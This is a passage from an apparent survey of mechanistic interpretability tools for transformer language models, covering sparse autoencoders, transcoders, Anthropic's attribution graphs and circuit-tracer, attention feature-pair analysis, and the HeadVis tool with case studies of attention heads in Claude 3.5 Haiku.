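*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) starts from one predicted token and displays only the parts of the model that contributed to it. The program works back from the last layer, estimates how much each attention link and feed-forward block added, and drops whatever falls below a threshold. Clicking on a link shows the head mainly responsible for it, with one grid for the head's attention weights and another for its contributions.

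The tool gets its activations from TransformerLens. It calculates contributions from a single run without intervening on the model, so it is faster than patching, by about 100 times according to Tufanov and colleagues. To find out whether the prediction depends on a path, a user still has to remove that path. The paper suggests uses such as finding components that amplify bias, but it doesn't work through an example.

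### Sparse features

All three tools describe a model by its own heads and neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, possibly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Sparse features are an attempt to recover the separate concepts. A feature is a direction in activation space, and a *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few of them:

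x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and penalizes active features, so nearly all the feature strengths, a, are zero for any one token. For example, if the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 4), the third feature alone reconstructs the activation exactly at a strength of 5, even though both neurons are active.

A *transcoder* also uses sparse features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that autoencoders rebuild activations, while transcoders imitate what a feed-forward block does with its input. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the block.

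Features come without names, so Neuronpedia, a website from Decode Research, gives each one a page with texts that activate it and, in many cases, an automatically written description. Such pages can create the interpretability illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reduce the risk by also showing texts that activate a feature only moderately, but they still made mistakes. For example, the sample texts led them to interpret one feature as "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught the error by testing the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a complete check that few other subjects allow.

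### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to draw the computation behind one predicted token as a graph. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. They trained up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When these features replace the feed-forward blocks, the resulting *replacement model* predicts the same next token as the 18-layer model about half the time, on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt. They add back the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's version, and fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee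 that the copy's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the added errors and the likely outputs. The weight of an edge from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's strength and w is how much the target's input changes per unit of it. Suppose one feature has strength 2 and weight 0.5, another has strength 3 and weight −0.2, and an error node contributes 0.4. The target then receives 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. Because attention and normalization are frozen, these contributions add up exactly.

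Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node to sum to 1. In the example, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the target supplies 40% of the input to the output node, the first feature's influence along that path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program adds up all such paths and keeps the most influential nodes. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these results:

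| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that remain in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. A graph small enough to read in one sitting usually omits much of the computation.

The user then names the nodes and groups similar ones into "supernodes". In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. All three matter here because the word starts with D, so they form one group. Naming and grouping nodes takes a lot of work, and different people may group them differently. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates both steps with a language model. It reports useful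 labels, but only for one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores each feature's layer and position.

### Testing the graph, and what it leaves out

An edge is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may reach the same output differently. Ameisen and colleagues test it by reversing the sign of a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph contains one path for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which looks like 9 + 9 in the last digit with the tens digit unchanged. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91, and they warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

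Across many features, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. This is good evidence for using the graphs to choose experiments, but their predictions were much worse many layers after a change. The case studies also tested whole groups of features at once and used the range of layers with the largest effect, both of which make a graph easier to confirm.

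Ameisen and colleagues describe several other gaps:

- The features miss part of the computation. The normalized reconstruction error was about 22% for Haiku, and in a request for malware written with scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graph couldn't show where the model's refusal came from.
- The graph contains only active features, although a model may answer a question because something switched off its "can't answer" features.
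- Features can be too specific. In twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active in all of them.
- The graph uses the attention weights without explaining them.

The last gap can leave a graph almost useless. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the output but not why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part.

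### The public circuit tracer

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the tools on 29 May 2025, first for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that the existing tools for finding, drawing and checking circuits were complex and spread over several libraries. Their tool combines the three steps. Neuronpedia hosts the interface, so people can make a graph without installing anything. For Gemma 2, they can also change features and see the new output.

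*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that making a graph with at most 7,500 features takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen 3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. According to its package page, *circuit-tracer* runs models through TransformerLens by default. Like the LIT module, this backend will have to move off the old `HookedTransformer` class. The alternative, nnsight, supports more models but is slower and still experimental.

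Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic and four other organizations later reviewed the method, reporting that Neuronpedia's users had by then made over 7,000 graphs. In Gemma 2, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", alongside shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. An attention viewer cannot display the intermediate Texas step.

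Transcoders can also break up structure in the original model. For example, other work suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but the graphs contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. Each graph describes only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but finding out how the model adds in general takes many related graphs.

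### Splitting attention into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the missing explanation of attention. Suppose features f with strengths a rebuild the residual stream at the query's position, and features g with strengths b do so at the key's position. With W_Q and W_K as the head's query and key matrices, and leaving aside scaling, the head's score for the two positions is then

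score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (W_Q fᵢ) · (W_K gⱼ) + bias and error terms

Each term belongs to one pair of features. This invented example has two features on each side:

| Query feature | Key feature | Strengths × interaction | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" (2) | "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "a name comes next" (2) | "first name" (1) | 2 × 1 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "sadness" (1) | "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | 1 × 3 × 0 | 0 |
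| "sadness" (1) | "first name" (1) | 1 × 1 × (−0.1) | −0.1 |

The score is 3.3, and nearly all of it comes from the first pair. BertViz's neuron view also splits a score into products, but it multiplies matching entries of the query and key vectors, and these entries usually have no clear meaning.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each link in the graph passes through each head, to find out which heads matter for that link. This is hard when the linked features are many layers apart. With 20 heads per layer, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million ways to pass through one head in each of five layers. They avoid this problem by training an autoencoder for the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. But this means contributions through the feed-forward blocks are no longer exactly additive and may apply only to the prompt being analyzed.

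For the second "Aunt", the heads that retrieved "Sally" matched both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of about 3% to 10% of the model's heads and left those heads' other inputs unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is strong evidence that the features matter for the prediction on this prompt.

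In another case, Haiku answers yes when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they clash. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first recalls the banana's color and then compares, as one might expect. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

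The method explains scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing positions. In the example from the start of this history, "dogs" had a score of 3 and a weight of 0.78. If "near" had scored 5 instead of 0, the weight of "dogs" would have dropped to about 0.12, even though the feature pairs behind its score would not have changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect competing positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

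In 2026, Neuronpedia added circuit tracing with attention from another group, OpenMOSS, which replaces the attention heads with a larger set of learned ones.

### HeadVis

*HeadVis*, a tool by Luger, Kamath and colleagues that Anthropic published on 4 May 2026, lets users investigate what a chosen head does across a whole dataset. Attribution graphs are used to find the heads involved in a given prompt.

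The first screen plots every head as a point, and the user chooses what the axes measure. The scores include the following:

- The *induction score* averages the same attention that Nanda's test for induction heads measured, but on ordinary text instead of random tokens.
- The *previous-token score* measures attention to the token just before.
- Entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few positions and high when it spreads its attention widely.

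Selecting a head in Anthropic's *headvis* shows the sequences in which that head attends most strongly. Each token's color shows the largest attention weight it gives to any other token, and hovering over the token shows where that attention goes. According to the code's documentation, the program also samples sequences from each tenth of the range, down to the weakest. Other panels list the tokens that most often act as queries and keys.

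HeadVis then maps the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. It calculates each output from both the attention weight and the value, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT. The map uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. Separate clusters suggest that the head does several things. Luger and colleagues treat this only as a hint, since clusters may differ in ways that don't affect attention.

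Finally, the user can select one attention link and split it into pairs of features from a dictionary of 10 million. One list, made with the 2025 method, gives the pairs that explain why the head attended there. A second list pairs features at the attended token with the features that the head writes at the query's position.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The simplest case is a head with a high induction score. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The feature pairs explain this, because a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line matches one for a line break after such a sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. An attention picture would show the link but not that it depends on rhyme.

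A second head, from an early layer, was already known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that the head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the two tokens of a year, such as "776" to "1" in 1776. The three uses form separate clusters on the maps. Luger and colleagues then tried every year in one fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and feature pairs had not revealed this limit, so it was still necessary to test more inputs.

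Earlier work had found that a third head helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the head's strongest examples in HeadVis is a multiple-choice question, and its map is a single cloud. In the feature pairs, the head seems to match content the model has marked as relevant with a position about to use it, for instance in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues guess that this is one general function, but have looked at only a handful of examples and can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

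The fourth head attends between places, but its top examples didn't make the pattern clear. Luger and colleagues tried their own sentences and noticed that it picks out the item that doesn't belong. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in a country when one is foreign. From the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four 98% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Consistent with this, a country's query vector had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities.

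One real example still looked odd, because the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambia-related features from the name of a Zambian nonprofit to "a". This head responded to those features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so the effect is real but varies considerably. Many of the head's other examples don't fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues consider their account incomplete.

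They don't know how often one function is spread over several heads. When that happens, studying a single head would be misleading. They have also studied only individual links, so they would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B". Some heads may do one thing that is too complicated to reduce to a few feature pairs.

### Over 36,000 heads in 37 models

Anthropic's public code contains the interface and detailed instructions for the data it needs, but not the working programs that produce the data. Users have to write these themselves, and Anthropic suggests having Claude do it. The company does not maintain the code. The features that the paper lists as missing from the release include typing in new sentences and ranking all heads on one link, both of which were important in the study of the fourth head. The documentation does include a specification for typing in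 new sentences.

A month later, Neuronpedia made HeadVis much easier to use. On 9 June, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the site had pages for over 36,000 heads in 37 models. Each head has a shareable link, and a Head Finder ranks a model's heads by score. Lin and Chanin use the Head Finder to find an induction head, among the 192 heads of a small Qwen 3.5 model, that follows a beetle's Latin name through a text.

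Splitting a link into features requires a trained dictionary for the layer the head reads. The post lists 14 new autoencoders for different models, each covering one layer, so splitting links throughout a model would require many more.

### HeadVis compared with BertViz

| | BertViz | HeadVis |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One input from the user | Many sequences from a dataset |
| Choosing a head | By the shape of its lines | By scores, or by shape |
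| Queries and keys | Entry by entry, for one input | Maps of many token pairs, and pairs of features |
| What the head moves | Not shown | Features read and written |
| Trying a new sentence | Immediate | Needs a running server |
| Preparation | A loaded model | Stored data for every head, plus a feature dictionary for some views |

HeadVis largely addresses the objection that a few chosen sentences prove little. It also samples weaker examples, which reduces the risk of judging a head only by its strongest ones. But a head may still look different in another dataset. Lin and Chanin used a single collection of texts for all 37 models, so the warning from Bolukbasi and colleagues about relying on one dataset still applies.

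HeadVis also addresses much of the complaint that attention weights ignore values, because it shows what the head writes. The "Ivory" and "a" example addresses another old problem, that a position can contain information from other words. BertViz would draw a line to "a" without showing why the head attends there. HeadVis can show why if the features are accurate and correctly named.

HeadVis does not settle the central question in the attention dispute, which was whether attention explains a prediction. It has a page for every head, including heads that might be removable without harming the model. In the four case studies, Luger and colleagues changed sentences and measured attention, but they didn't remove a head or change its activations and measure the output. Kamath and colleagues did this kind of test for the banana question. A HeadVis user can do it by ablating a head in TransformerLens,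 on the kind of text where the head was active.
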